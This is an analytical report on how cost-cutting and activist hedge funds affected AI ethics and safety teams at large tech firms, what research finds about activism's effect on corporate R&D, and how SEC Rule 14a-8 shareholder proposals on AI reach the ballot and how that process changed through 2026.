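Gerstner and Hohn asked for lower costs in general, not for cuts to AI safety or ethics work. That left managers to decide which jobs to cut, and a team that brings in no revenue is an easy choice. Several such teams disappeared in this period, some of them before the letters.

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, more than a month before Altimeter's letter. The team's roughly two dozen members, including engineers and ethicists, looked for possible harms in new products. In the November 2022 layoffs, Meta closed Probability, a machine-learning research group of about 50 people. During the 2023 cuts, it laid off the small group of scientists who had built an AI model for predicting protein structures. In a reorganisation in November 2023, more than a year after the letter, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most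 of the members to its generative AI division.

Alphabet's DeepMind closed its office in Edmonton, Canada, in January 2023. In February, Alphabet shut Everyday Robots, which had been teaching robots to do chores such as wiping tables. Google's best-known departures in AI ethics were those of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led its ethical AI team. They had left earlier, in December 2020 and February 2021, after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models.

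Other companies made similar cuts. Twitter dissolved its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, days after Musk bought the company. Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, although it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft made this cut without a public letter from an investor, so it is hard to blame the losses at Meta and Alphabet on Altimeter and TCI in particular. A general push to save money and the rush to release products after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 explain them better. Consistent with this, Zuckerberg told staff that more resources would go to the AI system that recommends content, the advertising business and the metaverse.

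### AI in the letters and spending since

Gerstner thought Meta was "incredibly well positioned" to improve its existing products with AI, and expected the technology to lead to new products that Meta could sell to billions of customers. He wanted the company to keep investing in AI while spending less overall.

Those two wishes were harder to combine than he suggested. In its forecast of 26 October, Meta attributed substantially all of the planned growth in its capital expenditure to AI capacity, so a $25 billion ceiling would probably have left it with fewer of the data centres and chips its AI work needed. The cheaper data-centre design that Meta adopted in February eased the conflict but didn't remove it.

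TCI said less about AI. Hohn's November requests concerned staff, pay, margins, Other Bets and buybacks, and his January letter doesn't mention AI. But DeepMind was still part of Other Bets at the time, so the demand to halve that group's losses formally covered one of the world's leading AI laboratories.

On its October 2022 results call, Meta (2022) told analysts that the surge in capital expenditure was largely for AI infrastructure and should fall as a proportion of revenue over the long term. Capital expenditure dipped from $32 billion in 2022 to about $28 billion in 2023, then rose to $39 billion in 2024. In late 2025, Meta expected to spend $70 billion to $72 billion that year, Newsday reported, more than a third of its revenue and up from 27 percent in 2022.

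Meta (2026) first forecast capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, then raised the range to $130 billion to $145 billion by its second-quarter results. The midpoint of the raised range is five and a half times the annual budget that Gerstner recommended. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from about $31 billion in 2022 to $91 billion in 2025, and it first planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. Reality Labs lost about $19 billion in 2025, nearly four times what Gerstner wanted Meta to spend on the metaverse, and Meta expected a similar loss in 2026.

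## What hedge fund activism does to research and innovation

Critics say activist hedge funds lift share prices by cutting spending that would have paid off years later. Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, made this complaint in a 2015 letter to the heads of the 500 largest listed companies in the United States, writing that pressure for quick results was leading managers to underinvest in innovation, skilled workers and equipment. Research is a good test of the claim because it costs money immediately and may earn nothing for a decade. Several studies find that companies spend less on research after a campaign. It is harder to say whether they lose anything valuable as a result, and the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

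### Smaller budgets and more patents

Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?*, began with 1,770 hedge fund campaigns from 1994 to 2007. They kept the 553 whose targets had filed at least one patent and reported some research spending in the previous five years.

Activists tend to pick companies that are already doing badly, so simply comparing these companies before and after a campaign would mislead. Brav and colleagues therefore paired each target with a company in the same industry and year that no hedge fund had targeted. They chose the company with the closest propensity score, which is its estimated likelihood of becoming a target based on its size, the ratio of its market value to its book value, its return on assets (profit as a proportion of assets) and the recent change in that return. The pairs were also similar on measures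 that were not used in the score. Both groups spent about 7 percent of their assets on research, and targets filed an average of 1.27 patents a year, compared with 1.37 for the companies they were paired with.

They then estimated the effect of a campaign as a difference between two differences, using up to five years of data on each side:

effect = (target after − target before) − (partner after − partner before)

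If patenting rises everywhere because the economy is booming, the rise appears in both brackets and cancels out.

Brav and colleagues measured output by counting the patents a company applied for each year and later obtained. They measured quality by counting how often later patents cited each one, and corrected for recent patents having had less time to be cited.

| Measure | Change at targets, relative to their partners |
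|---|---|
| Research spending | Down $11 million a year, about 20% of the sample average |
| Research spending as a proportion of assets | No significant change |
| New patents | Up about 15% |
| Citations per patent | Up about 15.5% |

Research spending fell in dollars but not as a proportion of assets, because the companies shrank. They sold divisions and cut capital expenditure as well as research spending, which counts against the idea that activists single out research.

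The 15 percent rise in patents starts from a low base, since more than half of the targets had filed none in the year before the campaign. For a company that files one patent a year, the estimate means roughly one extra patent every three years.

### Where the extra patents came from

The improvement in patenting is surprising, because most activists know little about their targets' technology and rarely mention innovation among their aims. Brav and colleagues think it happens because companies become more focused. The gain was large at companies whose patents had been spread over many fields, but statistically indistinguishable from zero at companies that had already specialised. Patents rose by about 19 percent in a company's main field and did not rise in its most marginal one.

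Targets also began selling more of their existing patents, especially those furthest from their main business. Other inventors had been citing these patents less and less before the sale, but cited them more afterward. Brav and colleagues take this as a sign that the patents had gone to companies better able to use them.

Something similar seems to have happened to inventors. After a campaign, inventor departures rose by about 6 percent and arrivals by about 9 percent, relative to the matched companies. Inventors who stayed increased their three-year output by about 1.1 patents more than their counterparts elsewhere. Those who left did about as well at their new employers, though the evidence for them is weaker. But these figures include only inventors who filed a patent both before and after the campaign. They omit researchers who lost their jobs and never patented again, so the finding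 about leavers applies only to those who kept patenting.

Brav and colleagues tested in several ways whether activists are simply good at spotting companies that are about to improve. They looked at the 23 percent of cases where managers fought the activist, because those managers were presumably not planning the same changes already. Patents still rose by about 15 percent in these cases, although the smaller sample makes that estimate less certain. In another 79 cases, a fund that already held its shares as a passive investor switched to an activist's Schedule 13D filing. Those companies later filed about 12 percent more patents than companies where the funds stayed passive.

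These tests make stock-picking alone an unlikely explanation. They don't show what would happen at a company that activists would not normally choose, and Brav and colleagues don't claim that they do.

### Research that never becomes a patent

A company can raise its patents per research dollar without inventing anything more. Suppose a company spends $80 million a year on product research, which yields 40 patents, and $20 million on basic science and safety testing, which yield none. If an activist persuades managers to close everything that yields no patents, the company will get the same 40 patents from $80 million of research spending instead of $100 million.

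| | Before | After the closure | After the closure, with 15% more patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product research | $80 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Basic science and safety testing | $20 million | $0 | $0 |
| Patents | 40 | 40 | 46 |
| Patents per $1 million | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.575 |

In the middle column, patents per dollar rise by 25 percent although the researchers are no more inventive. In general, if a company spends *A* on research that produces patents and *B* on research that doesn't, closing the second kind raises the ratio by *B* ÷ *A*. The last column has a 20 percent smaller budget and 15 percent more patents, which is close to the average that Brav and colleagues found. The companies they studied may instead have achieved this by dropping wasteful projects. Patent data can't distinguish the two explanations, because a cancelled safety test doesn't show up in patent or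 citation counts.

Scientific articles offer a partial check, since companies publish much research that they never patent. Elia Ferracuti and Rahul Vashishtha of Duke University, with a colleague at the University of Utah, compared companies that hedge funds had targeted with similar ones that they had not. In *How Hedge Fund Activism Contributes to the Retreat from Corporate Science*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that targets published 14 to 20 percent fewer scientific articles over the following five years. The drop was especially large in high-impact journals, so companies were cutting more than their weakest work. The public has an interest in this research because anyone can build on a published article, but a shareholder might not want to pay for work that competitors can use.

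Fuqua School of Business' *How Hedge Fund Activism Leads Companies Away From Basic Research* uses the chemical company DuPont as an example. The activist fund Trian criticised DuPont's research and spent about $8 million on a board contest in 2015. Trian lost the vote, but DuPont's chief executive left within months. The company then laid off staff and cut research spending, which weakened the Experimental Station, its best-known laboratory.

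The findings of more patents and fewer articles are compatible, and together they suggest a move from science towards products. The two research teams disagree about novelty. Ferracuti and colleagues found that targets turned to more derivative inventions, whereas Brav and colleagues found that targets' patents began to draw on a wider range of fields. The teams may have measured different things or studied different companies. Until someone reconciles their results, the decline in publishing is better supported than any claim about how original the remaining research is.

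### The dispute over long-run value

Cutting research might still be good for shareholders if the research was wasteful. In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015) followed targets for five years after a campaign and found no support for the claim that activists damage companies in the long run. A target's share price typically jumps when an activist appears, and they found no evidence that the jump later reverses or that the shares do badly after the activist sells. They also examined campaigns to limit investment, which critics dislike most, and found no sign that early gains came at the expense of later performance.

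Coffee and Palia (2016), in *The Wolf at the Door*, reviewed the existing research and judged it much more mixed. They worried most that activism has the side effect of severe cuts in long-term investment, particularly research, both at targets and at companies that merely fear becoming targets. If they are right, studies that compare targets with matched companies can understate the effect of activism. Suppose a target cuts research by 20 percent and its matched company, fearing it will be targeted too, cuts by 5 percent. The comparison would put the effect of activism at 15 points and miss the matched company's cut.

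Much of the remaining disagreement is about which companies to compare the targets with. Suppose a target's return on assets falls from 10 percent to 6 and then recovers to 7 after a campaign. Compared with a company that has always earned 6 percent, the target seems to have gained one percentage point. But another company that fell from 10 percent to 6 might also recover to 7 with no activist involved, and compared with that company, the target has gained nothing.

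Cremers, Giambona and colleagues (2015), in *Hedge Fund Activism and Long-Term Firm Value*, matched targets with companies that had been performing just as poorly and found that the targets' value improved less. Cremers, Masconale and Sepe, in *Activist Hedge Funds and the Corporation*, likewise found that similar companies did better in the long term when activists left them alone. The law firm Wachtell Lipton, in a 2015 memo with the same title as the 2015 paper, welcomed that paper as evidence that activism is more likely to destroy value than to create it. The firm defends companies against activists, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Bebchuk had long argued in public for stronger shareholder rights.

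deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-term economic consequences of hedge fund activist interventions*, are more useful here because Brav gave them his own data. Their disagreement with the earlier work therefore owes more to method than to which campaigns each side chose to count. They studied 1,964 campaigns from 1994 to 2011. When they matched companies on the level of return on assets, as earlier researchers had, targets seemed to improve. When they also matched on size and on the trend over the preceding years, the improvement vanished. The stricter match had a cost, since they found no suitable partner for 288 targets, mostly smaller companies, and had to leave them out.

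The patent results are fairly robust by this standard, because Brav and colleagues included the recent change in profits in their propensity score. The choice of control group casts more doubt on the claim that activists make companies more profitable.

### Why the smallest companies change the answer

deHaan and colleagues also showed how much depends on a few tiny companies. With every target counted equally, shares returned 5.9 percent more than those of comparable companies over two years. But the smallest fifth of targets, worth $22 million each on average, returned 36 percent more, while the other four fifths returned 1.6 percent less. Those two figures reproduce the overall average:

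0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × (−1.6) = 5.9

The average target in the whole sample was worth $791 million, so the smallest fifth made up only about half a percent of the targets' combined value. When deHaan and colleagues weighted each company by its market value, the two-year return was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Weighting every company equally is a reasonable way to estimate what a typical campaign does to a typical target, but a poor way to estimate how activism affects the savings of investors as a group, because nearly all their money is in larger companies. The patent results have the same weakness, since a company with a $50 million research budget counted as much as one with a $500 million budget.

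Targets that were later acquired also account for nearly all the long-run gains. These companies, 19 percent of all targets, returned 26.4 percent more than comparable shares, weighted by value. Companies that stayed listed for at least two years had no significant gain. Activists may therefore create value mainly by putting companies up for sale, rather than by improving how the companies or their laboratories are run.

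None of this shows that activists harm the average shareholder, and deHaan and colleagues say so. They found little consistent change in research spending relative to company size. Capital expenditure fell consistently when they weighted companies by size but showed no significant change when they did not, so the larger targets were the ones that cut back.

### Staff, investment and social performance

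*The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Baker, 2021) compared companies targeted by activist hedge funds with similar companies and found no gain in operating performance and no significant long-term returns. It also found that targets paid more to shareholders, invested less and employed fewer people.

DesJardine and Durand (2020) report harsher findings in *Disentangling the effects of hedge fund activism*. Targets' market value and profitability rose only briefly, while their operating cash flow fell immediately and stayed low. Targets also cut staff, research and capital expenditure, and their corporate social performance declined. Corporate social performance means how well a company treats its employees, its surroundings and the public, and is usually measured with scores from rating firms. These scores are crude, but they cover activities that patents and profits leave out.

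Companies that activists target seem to shrink and pay out more cash. At the larger ones, there is little sign that this benefits shareholders in the long run. Critics of activism have good evidence that investment falls, but much weaker evidence that the company's value also falls.

### Going public changes research before any activist arrives

A company has to list its shares before an activist can buy them on the market, and listing may itself affect research. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the stock market falls, so he used swings in the Nasdaq index just after filing to separate the effect of listing from differences in the companies' quality.

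Companies that went public produced about as many patents as before, but citations to them fell by roughly 40 percent relative to companies that stayed private. Skilled inventors left, and those who remained became less productive. The listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from outside.

Bernstein studied young companies, whereas activists usually target mature ones with spare cash. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is more like the companies in his study. If his results apply to it, its research could become more cautious without any pressure from a hedge fund.

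### How much applies to an AI lab

None of these studies measures what a campaign does to a frontier lab, so any lesson for one is an inference. The general direction of the results, particularly the lower investment at larger targets, is more likely to apply than the exact percentages. The average target in the patent study was worth $632 million, and half were worth less than $222 million. Alphabet and Microsoft are worth thousands of times as much, and most of the campaigns took place before 2008.

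The gains from focus probably depend on the kind of developer. Alphabet owns many businesses with little in common, so it resembles the companies where patents increased most. TCI's 2022 complaint about Other Bets was an argument for focus. Anthropic has one main business, so an activist would find few neglected patents or unrelated divisions to sell and would have to look for savings in the core business.

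Safety research rarely produces patents, and much of its benefit goes to people who own no shares in the lab. A team can spend a year testing whether a model will deceive its users and find a reason to delay a product. By the measures in the patent study, closing that team would make the lab more efficient. The fall in scientific publishing is the closest evidence that campaigns put such work at risk, but this is only an analogy, because AI safety researchers mostly publish through conferences and online papers, and a lab may keep its most important test results private.

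A hedge fund looking for large savings would probably start with data centres and chips, though, because developers spend far more on them than on safety research. Even if a developer employed 500 safety researchers at $1 million each, a generous assumption, they would cost $500 million a year, less than 0.4 percent of the midpoint of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026. The larger targets in the study by deHaan and colleagues also made their cuts in capital expenditure.

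A cut in computing power could still hurt safety work, because safety researchers need chips for their experiments and compete for them with product teams. Safety researchers can run short of chips even without an activist's involvement. In 2023 OpenAI, which had no listed shares, promised a fifth of its secured computing power to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. If a fund forced a lab to buy fewer chips, the competition for them would presumably get worse, even if the fund never mentioned safety. But the lab might also train its next model more slowly, which would give safety researchers more time.

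An activist who expects to hold shares for about two years, as the funds in the patent study typically did, also has some reason to protect safety work. One serious accident could drive away a lab's customers or bring in strict regulation, and the share price would fall before the fund could sell. Brav and colleagues found that targets kept up the work closest to their main business and shed the rest. The fund's support for safety work would therefore depend largely on whether managers could persuade it that customers buy the lab's models partly because they trust them.

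## How a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot under Rule 14a-8

Under Rule 14a-8, someone with $2,000 of a developer's shares can put a request to every other shareholder, without first winning over a hedge fund. The request might be that the developer protect its safety work, or only describe it. The company pays to print and send it.

The SEC adopted the first version of the rule in 1942. According to the Congressional Research Service, the SEC reasoned that a company misleads shareholders if its voting materials omit a proposal that managers know someone will raise at the meeting. Since 1947, a company that wants to leave out a proposal has had to file its reasons with the SEC. Companies soon began asking in advance whether SEC staff would recommend legal action over the omission. If the staff sided with the company, they replied with a no-action letter saying they would not object.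 The letters were not binding, but in practice they determined which proposals shareholders voted on. The staff gave up that role in two steps, in November 2025 and August 2026.

### Filing a proposal at Apple

One AI proposal at Apple went through the old procedure from start to finish. On 12 September 2023, the advisory firm Segal Marco submitted the proposal to Apple for the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds. The funds wanted a public report on how Apple used AI in its business, along with any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The SEC (2024) published the letters that followed.

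The SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, a copy of the rule's text, sets out who may file. A shareholder must have held voting shares without a break, for a time that depends on their value:

- at least $2,000 of shares for three years
- at least $15,000 for two years
- at least $25,000 for one year

The AFL-CIO funds qualified with $25,000 held for a year. Small holders can't pool their shares to reach one of these amounts.

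The waiting periods limit who can file at newly listed companies. An investor who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares at its IPO in November 2026 can't file until November 2027. One who bought $2,000, or about 25 shares at the IPO price, can't file until November 2029. Employees and early backers who already held voting shares may qualify sooner.

Each person may file one proposal per meeting, and it may not exceed 500 words, including the argument for it. In their proposals, the AFL-CIO funds warned of biased hiring software, mass layoffs, invasions of privacy and fake videos in elections. They also mentioned the 2023 Hollywood strikes, in which writers and performers objected to AI.

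For a regular annual meeting, the proposal must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. The filer must also offer the company a time to talk that falls 10 to 30 days after filing. Segal Marco offered 22 or 25 September, and the earlier date just met the 10-day minimum. If the filer breaks one of these procedural rules, the company has 14 days to point it out, and the filer then has 14 days to correct it. The filer or a representative must present the proposal at the annual meeting. If neither appears and they have no good excuse, the company may refuse that filer's proposals for the next two calendar years.

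### Grounds for leaving a proposal out

The rule gives companies 13 grounds for exclusion and puts the burden of proof on them. Four of these grounds matter most for AI.

Companies rely heavily on the exclusion for "ordinary business". Shareholders who meet once a year can't sensibly decide whom to hire or which supplier to use, so a company may leave out proposals on such matters. The SEC has long made an exception for proposals that focus on a social issue important enough to go beyond daily business. A company may still leave these out if shareholders use them to micromanage, for example by asking for intricate detail or dictating how managers must carry out a complex policy.

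The economic relevance exclusion lets a company omit a proposal about operations that account for less than 5 percent of its total assets, net earnings and gross sales, unless they are otherwise significantly related to its business. A supermarket chain with $100 billion in sales could try to exclude a proposal about an AI shopping assistant that brings in $1 billion. Anthropic could not use this exclusion against a proposal about its AI models, because they are its main business.

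A company may also exclude a proposal that it has already substantially implemented. A developer that publishes long safety reports could use this ground against a general request for transparency, so a shareholder would do better to ask for something the reports lack, such as the results of a particular kind of test.

The remaining ground for exclusion is that the proposal is improper under state law. A proposal that orders the board to act usually is improper. Under a note in the rule, the SEC assumes that a proposal worded as a request is proper unless the company shows otherwise, though SEC Chairman Paul Atkins cast doubt on that assumption in October 2025.

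### Apple and Disney lose

Apple's lawyers wrote to the SEC on 23 October 2023, asking to exclude the proposal because it dealt with ordinary business. They argued that it concerned Apple's choice of technology, and noted that SEC staff had let other companies exclude proposals on smart electricity meters and internet service for poorer customers. They also argued that the proposal amounted to micromanagement, because a report on all of Apple's uses of AI would cover everything from product research to building management. Apple accepted that some uses of AI raise important social questions, but argued that the proposal was too broad to focus on any of them.

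The AFL-CIO funds answered on 20 November that the ethics of AI had become a major public issue. They cited congressional hearings and a database of nearly 1,200 incidents and controversies involving AI since 2009, 192 of them in 2023. They noted that Microsoft had already published its own standard for responsible AI.

On 3 January 2024 the SEC staff sided with the funds, explaining in one sentence that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters and does not seek to micromanage the Company." Apple had little time left to object before 11 January, the earliest date it could publish its final proxy statement. A company must file its reasons for excluding a proposal at least 80 days before publishing that statement, and Apple had filed on 23 October.

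The SEC staff denied Disney's request to exclude the proposal on the same day and in the same words. SEC (2024) correspondence shows that New York City pension funds had joined the AFL-CIO funds in filing the Disney proposal, and that they also asked about the board's role in overseeing AI. Tonkovic (2024) describes an argument particular to Disney, that using AI to create artistic works was fundamental to its business and raised intellectual property questions too complex for shareholders. In April the staff also refused to let Paramount exclude the proposal (SEC, 2024). Apple's shareholders rejected the proposal there in February 2024.

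### Filing again after a defeat

A filer can resubmit a losing proposal the following year if enough shareholders supported it. A company may exclude a proposal if shareholders voted on substantially the same subject in the past five calendar years, the latest vote took place in the past three, and support in that vote fell below a threshold. The threshold is 5 percent of votes cast if shareholders have voted on the subject once in those five years, 15 percent if twice, and 25 percent if three or more times.

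The rule does not adjust for founders' extra votes. The table shows how much support a proposal would need from outside shareholders at three companies if everyone votes and the controlling founders oppose it.

| Earlier votes on the subject | Threshold | Outside support needed at Alphabet | At Meta | At SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 11% | 13% | 28% |
| Two | 15% | 32% | 38% | 85% |
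| Three or more | 25% | 53% | 64% | Impossible |

At SpaceX, Musk could make any proposal he opposes excludable after its third vote, even if every other shareholder supported it.

Glass Lewis reports that the National Legal and Policy Center's proposal on AI training data received 10.2 percent of the vote at Meta and 12.3 percent at Alphabet in 2026, after similar results in 2025. Both results are below the 15 percent needed to resubmit a proposal after a second vote, so both companies may exclude it through 2029. If the founders voted against it, about 26 percent of the other votes at each company were in favour.

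### How the SEC staff withdrew

When the staff ruled on Apple and Disney, they were following Staff Legal Bulletin 14L, their 2021 guidance. Under it, they considered whether an issue had a broad effect on society, not whether it was significant for the particular company. In February 2025 they replaced it with Staff Legal Bulletin 14M. A&O Shearman's *SEC ends shareholder proposal no-action relief process* (2026) explains that the new bulletin restored the company-by-company test for ordinary business and economic relevance, and brought back older guidance on micromanagement. These changes gave companies more grounds to exclude proposals.

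This change should hurt AI proposals more at an insurer or a restaurant chain than at an AI developer, where the social effects of AI are hard to separate from the business. Even Apple might have struggled to exclude an AI proposal under the new test, since its lawyers had told the SEC that AI was integral to virtually all of its products. But a frontier lab could still use the micromanagement guidance to exclude a detailed request, such as one that specified which safety tests to run.

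On 17 November 2025 the staff stopped judging most requests. The SEC (2025) attributed this to the backlog after a long government shutdown and to the large body of guidance already available. For the season from October 2025 to September 2026, the staff would rule only on whether a proposal was improper under state law. If a company stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion on any other ground, the staff would not check whether it was right and would reply that they did not object.

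Earlier rulings also lost much of their force. *SEC Reshapes Shareholder Proposal Review* (Farkas, Rosner and colleagues, 2026) cites a footnote in the November statement under which a company may have a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal even if the staff once refused to let another company exclude the same one. The AFL-CIO's victory over Apple would therefore not have stopped a company from excluding an identical proposal in 2026. But the paper also cites a University of Delaware survey in which both companies and shareholders complained that, under the old system, the staff's decisions varied too much from year to year.

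SEC staff completed their withdrawal from reviewing companies' plans to exclude shareholder proposals on 14 August 2026. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) ended the staff's no-objection letters and their rulings on state law, which no company had requested that season. Many securities lawyers had expected the move, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Announces Decision to Stop Responding to Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests* (2026). A company that plans to exclude a proposal must still file its reasons with the SEC at least 80 days before it files its definitive proxy statement, and send a copy to the shareholder who submitted the proposal.

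Tim Smith of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a network of faith-based investors, objected in ICCR's *Statement on the SEC's Decision to Discontinue Responding to No-Action Requests* (2026) that the decision left companies and investors "in uncharted waters". Keel, May and colleagues, who advise companies, thought in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (2026) that the August decision changed little, because the letters it ended had never involved a review. They are probably right about August, but shareholders had lost an impartial review nine months earlier. The SEC has since proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 itself.

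### Fewer filings and fewer attempts to exclude

Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in the 2026 season, down 17 percent from 951 in 2025 (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). A&O Shearman reports a smaller fall of 12.9 percent for companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. The staff's withdrawal in November 2025 can't account for the whole decline, because filings were already falling and political hostility to environmental and social proposals had grown.

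Companies filed 53.7 percent fewer exclusion notices than they had filed requests the year before, and a larger proportion of proposals reached a vote, although many investors had feared that companies would start excluding proposals freely. A&O Shearman found that many companies were reluctant to exclude a proposal unless earlier staff rulings supported the exclusion. Under the old system, a no-action letter gave a company some protection if the filer complained. In 2026, a company that excluded a proposal had to be ready to defend its decision in court.

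Zepralka and colleagues counted about 191 exclusion notices in 2026. The staff sent no-objection letters in 158 cases, companies did not ask for a reply in 15, and the other 18 notices were withdrawn. The number of proposals about AI rose from 18 to 20 while the total number of proposals fell. Since 2024, an average of 90 percent of AI proposals have reached a vote each year, compared with about 70 percent of all proposals in 2026.

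Amazon used exclusion more than any other large AI developer. In 2025, it tried to exclude 12 proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. *AI Proxy Wars* (Rinkerman, 2025) describes one proposal that survived, which asked how Amazon would meet its climate commitments given the energy needs of AI and its planned data centres. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals, and none went to a vote.

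Amazon kept eight proposals off the ballot in 2025 and seven in 2026. If a third of the seven had survived Amazon's challenge, as in 2025, shareholders would have voted on two or three of them. Alphabet filed one notice each year, while Meta filed two in 2025 and none in 2026.

### Excluded shareholders go to court

A shareholder can ask a federal court to order the company to include a proposal in its proxy statement. Shareholders filed six such lawsuits in the 2026 season, none of them over AI. They had filed fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026).

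| Company | Who sued | Subject of the proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | New York City pension fund | Data on workforce diversity | Settled in nine days; AT&T agreed to print the proposal |
| PepsiCo | Individual backed by the animal rights group PETA | Not an issue in the case, which concerned filing errors | Settled the next day; PepsiCo agreed to print the proposal |
| Axon | Nathan Cummings Foundation | Political spending | Settled in under three weeks; Axon agreed to publish information |
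| BJ's Wholesale Club | New York State pension fund | Deforestation | Court ordered BJ's to print the proposal |
| UnitedHealth | Fonds des Missions | A report from the company | Court refused to order printing; the filer dropped the case |
| Chubb | As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group | Recovering climate losses from those responsible | Court refused to order printing; case still open in August 2026 |

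Four of the six filers who sued got their proposal printed or won some disclosure. That is a good record, but filers probably sued over their strongest cases, and the six lawsuits cover only about 3 percent of companies' exclusion notices. Suing costs far more than writing to the SEC, so a small shareholder without a wealthy backer will rarely do it.

Judges ruling on ordinary business looked closely at what each proposal was about. In the BJ's case, the court found that the proposal focused on deforestation, a recognised social issue, and tied it to the company's own-label products. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *District Courts Weigh in on Shareholder Proposal Exclusions* quotes the court as calling any effect on daily operations an "incidental byproduct". As You Sow failed in the Chubb case because it had not explained why its proposal was about climate change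 and not the insurer's routine decisions about recovering money, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *As You Sow v. Chubb Ltd* (2026).

If other courts follow this approach, an AI proposal will have a better chance when it connects a particular harm to a product, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to children. The Apple proposal, which covered every use of AI in the business, might have done worse in court than it did before the SEC staff.

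A filer has little time to sue, because it may learn of the exclusion only 80 days before the final proxy statement. The New York State fund sued BJ's on 2 March and got a court order on 22 April, 51 days later. BJ's then printed the proposal, and the two sides ended the case on 6 May, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *DiNapoli v. BJ's Wholesale Club Holdings, Inc* (2026).

ICCR and As You Sow also sued the SEC in March 2026. They argued that the November policy was in effect a new rule, which the SEC should have opened to public comment before adopting. A&O Shearman's August overview mentions no ruling in that case.

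### Why filers withdraw their proposals

Many proposals never reach a vote because the filer withdraws them in return for a concession. An advisory proposal doesn't bind the board even if it passes, and no AI proposal had won a majority by mid-2026. A filer may therefore gain more from a company's promise to publish a report than from a vote that fails with respectable support. By agreeing to a concession, the company avoids a public argument and the risk of an embarrassing result.

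The Nathan Cummings Foundation's case against Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, shows what a filer can gain. The court had ordered Axon to produce a witness on 11 March who could testify about its records of political contributions, but Axon settled two days before the hearing. Jones Day reports that Axon agreed to disclose its political spending policies and certain contributions over the next five years. In return, the foundation promised not to file another proposal on the subject during that time.

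Withdrawing also protects a filer from the resubmission thresholds, which apply only to proposals that went to a vote. A group that expects 4 percent support can accept a modest concession and file again the next year, unless it has promised not to. If it insists on a vote and gets 4 percent, the company can exclude proposals on the same subject for three years. But a withdrawn proposal produces no public vote count, which could have helped the filer in later talks.

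The staff's rulings used to give filers leverage in these negotiations. After the January 2024 decisions, Brandon Rees of the AFL-CIO suggested they could lead to agreements with Apple and Disney, according to Reuters' *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI*. Since November 2025, filers have needed another threat. A large pension fund can sue, or ask investors to vote against directors. A&O Shearman suggests that well-funded filers may warn companies in the 2027 season that excluding proposals aggressively could invite such tactics. At Meta or SpaceX, where the founder's votes decide every board election, a campaign against directors could embarrass the company but could not remove any of them.

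## Shareholder proposals under state law and company bylaws

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. Companies would then have to print a shareholder's proposal only if state law or their own governing documents required it, and state law currently doesn't. Comments closed on 20 November. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a shareholder-rights advocate's arguments against the plan, reports that the commissioners had not taken a final vote as of 1 December.

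McRitchie warns that the vote could come before the 2027 annual meeting season. But National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026) reports that the current rule stays in effect for that season, and the law firm A&O Shearman also thinks a final decision is unlikely to affect it (*Filling The Void*, 2026).

### Does the SEC have the power to keep the rule?

The SEC's two-page summary *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) mainly argues that Rule 14a-8 goes beyond what Congress authorised. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC regulate how people solicit proxies, but the SEC now holds that the section doesn't let it regulate shareholders' rights under state law, including the right to propose something for a vote. It admits that the rule is old, but replies that "agencies may not add to their powers by adverse possession",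 the doctrine that lets a squatter gain ownership of land by occupying it for long enough.

Investors had argued the opposite in a petition to the SEC, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*. They read Section 14(a) as giving the SEC broad power to regulate proxy statements in the public interest and to protect investors, and noted that the SEC had repeatedly claimed this authority, for example in 1976.

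The dispute is over whether the federal rule creates a right or protects one that shareholders already have. In 1943 the SEC's chairman told Congress that a shareholder who could once address a meeting could now address only "the assembled proxies which are lying at the head of the table." On that view, state law gives shareholders the right to raise a matter, and the federal rule merely lets absent voters hear about it. But the SEC later added its own conditions, such as letting companies exclude proposals that shareholders have repeatedly rejected. A court could find some of these conditions unlawful even if it accepted the original idea as lawful.

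A&O Shearman calls the SEC's position "startling" because a rule that is unlawful now has presumably been unlawful for much of the time it has existed. The firm expects a lawsuit if the SEC goes ahead. Federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, following a 2024 Supreme Court decision, so the SEC's new position would not settle whether the rule is lawful.

### The policy reasons and the objections to them

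The SEC also argues that the assumptions behind the rule no longer hold. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains that the SEC adopted it when proposals were few, cheap to print and generally supported by managers, whereas proposals now take up managers' time and rarely win a majority. The SEC adds that filers withdraw so many proposals that they seem to use the rule mainly to start negotiations, which they could do online.

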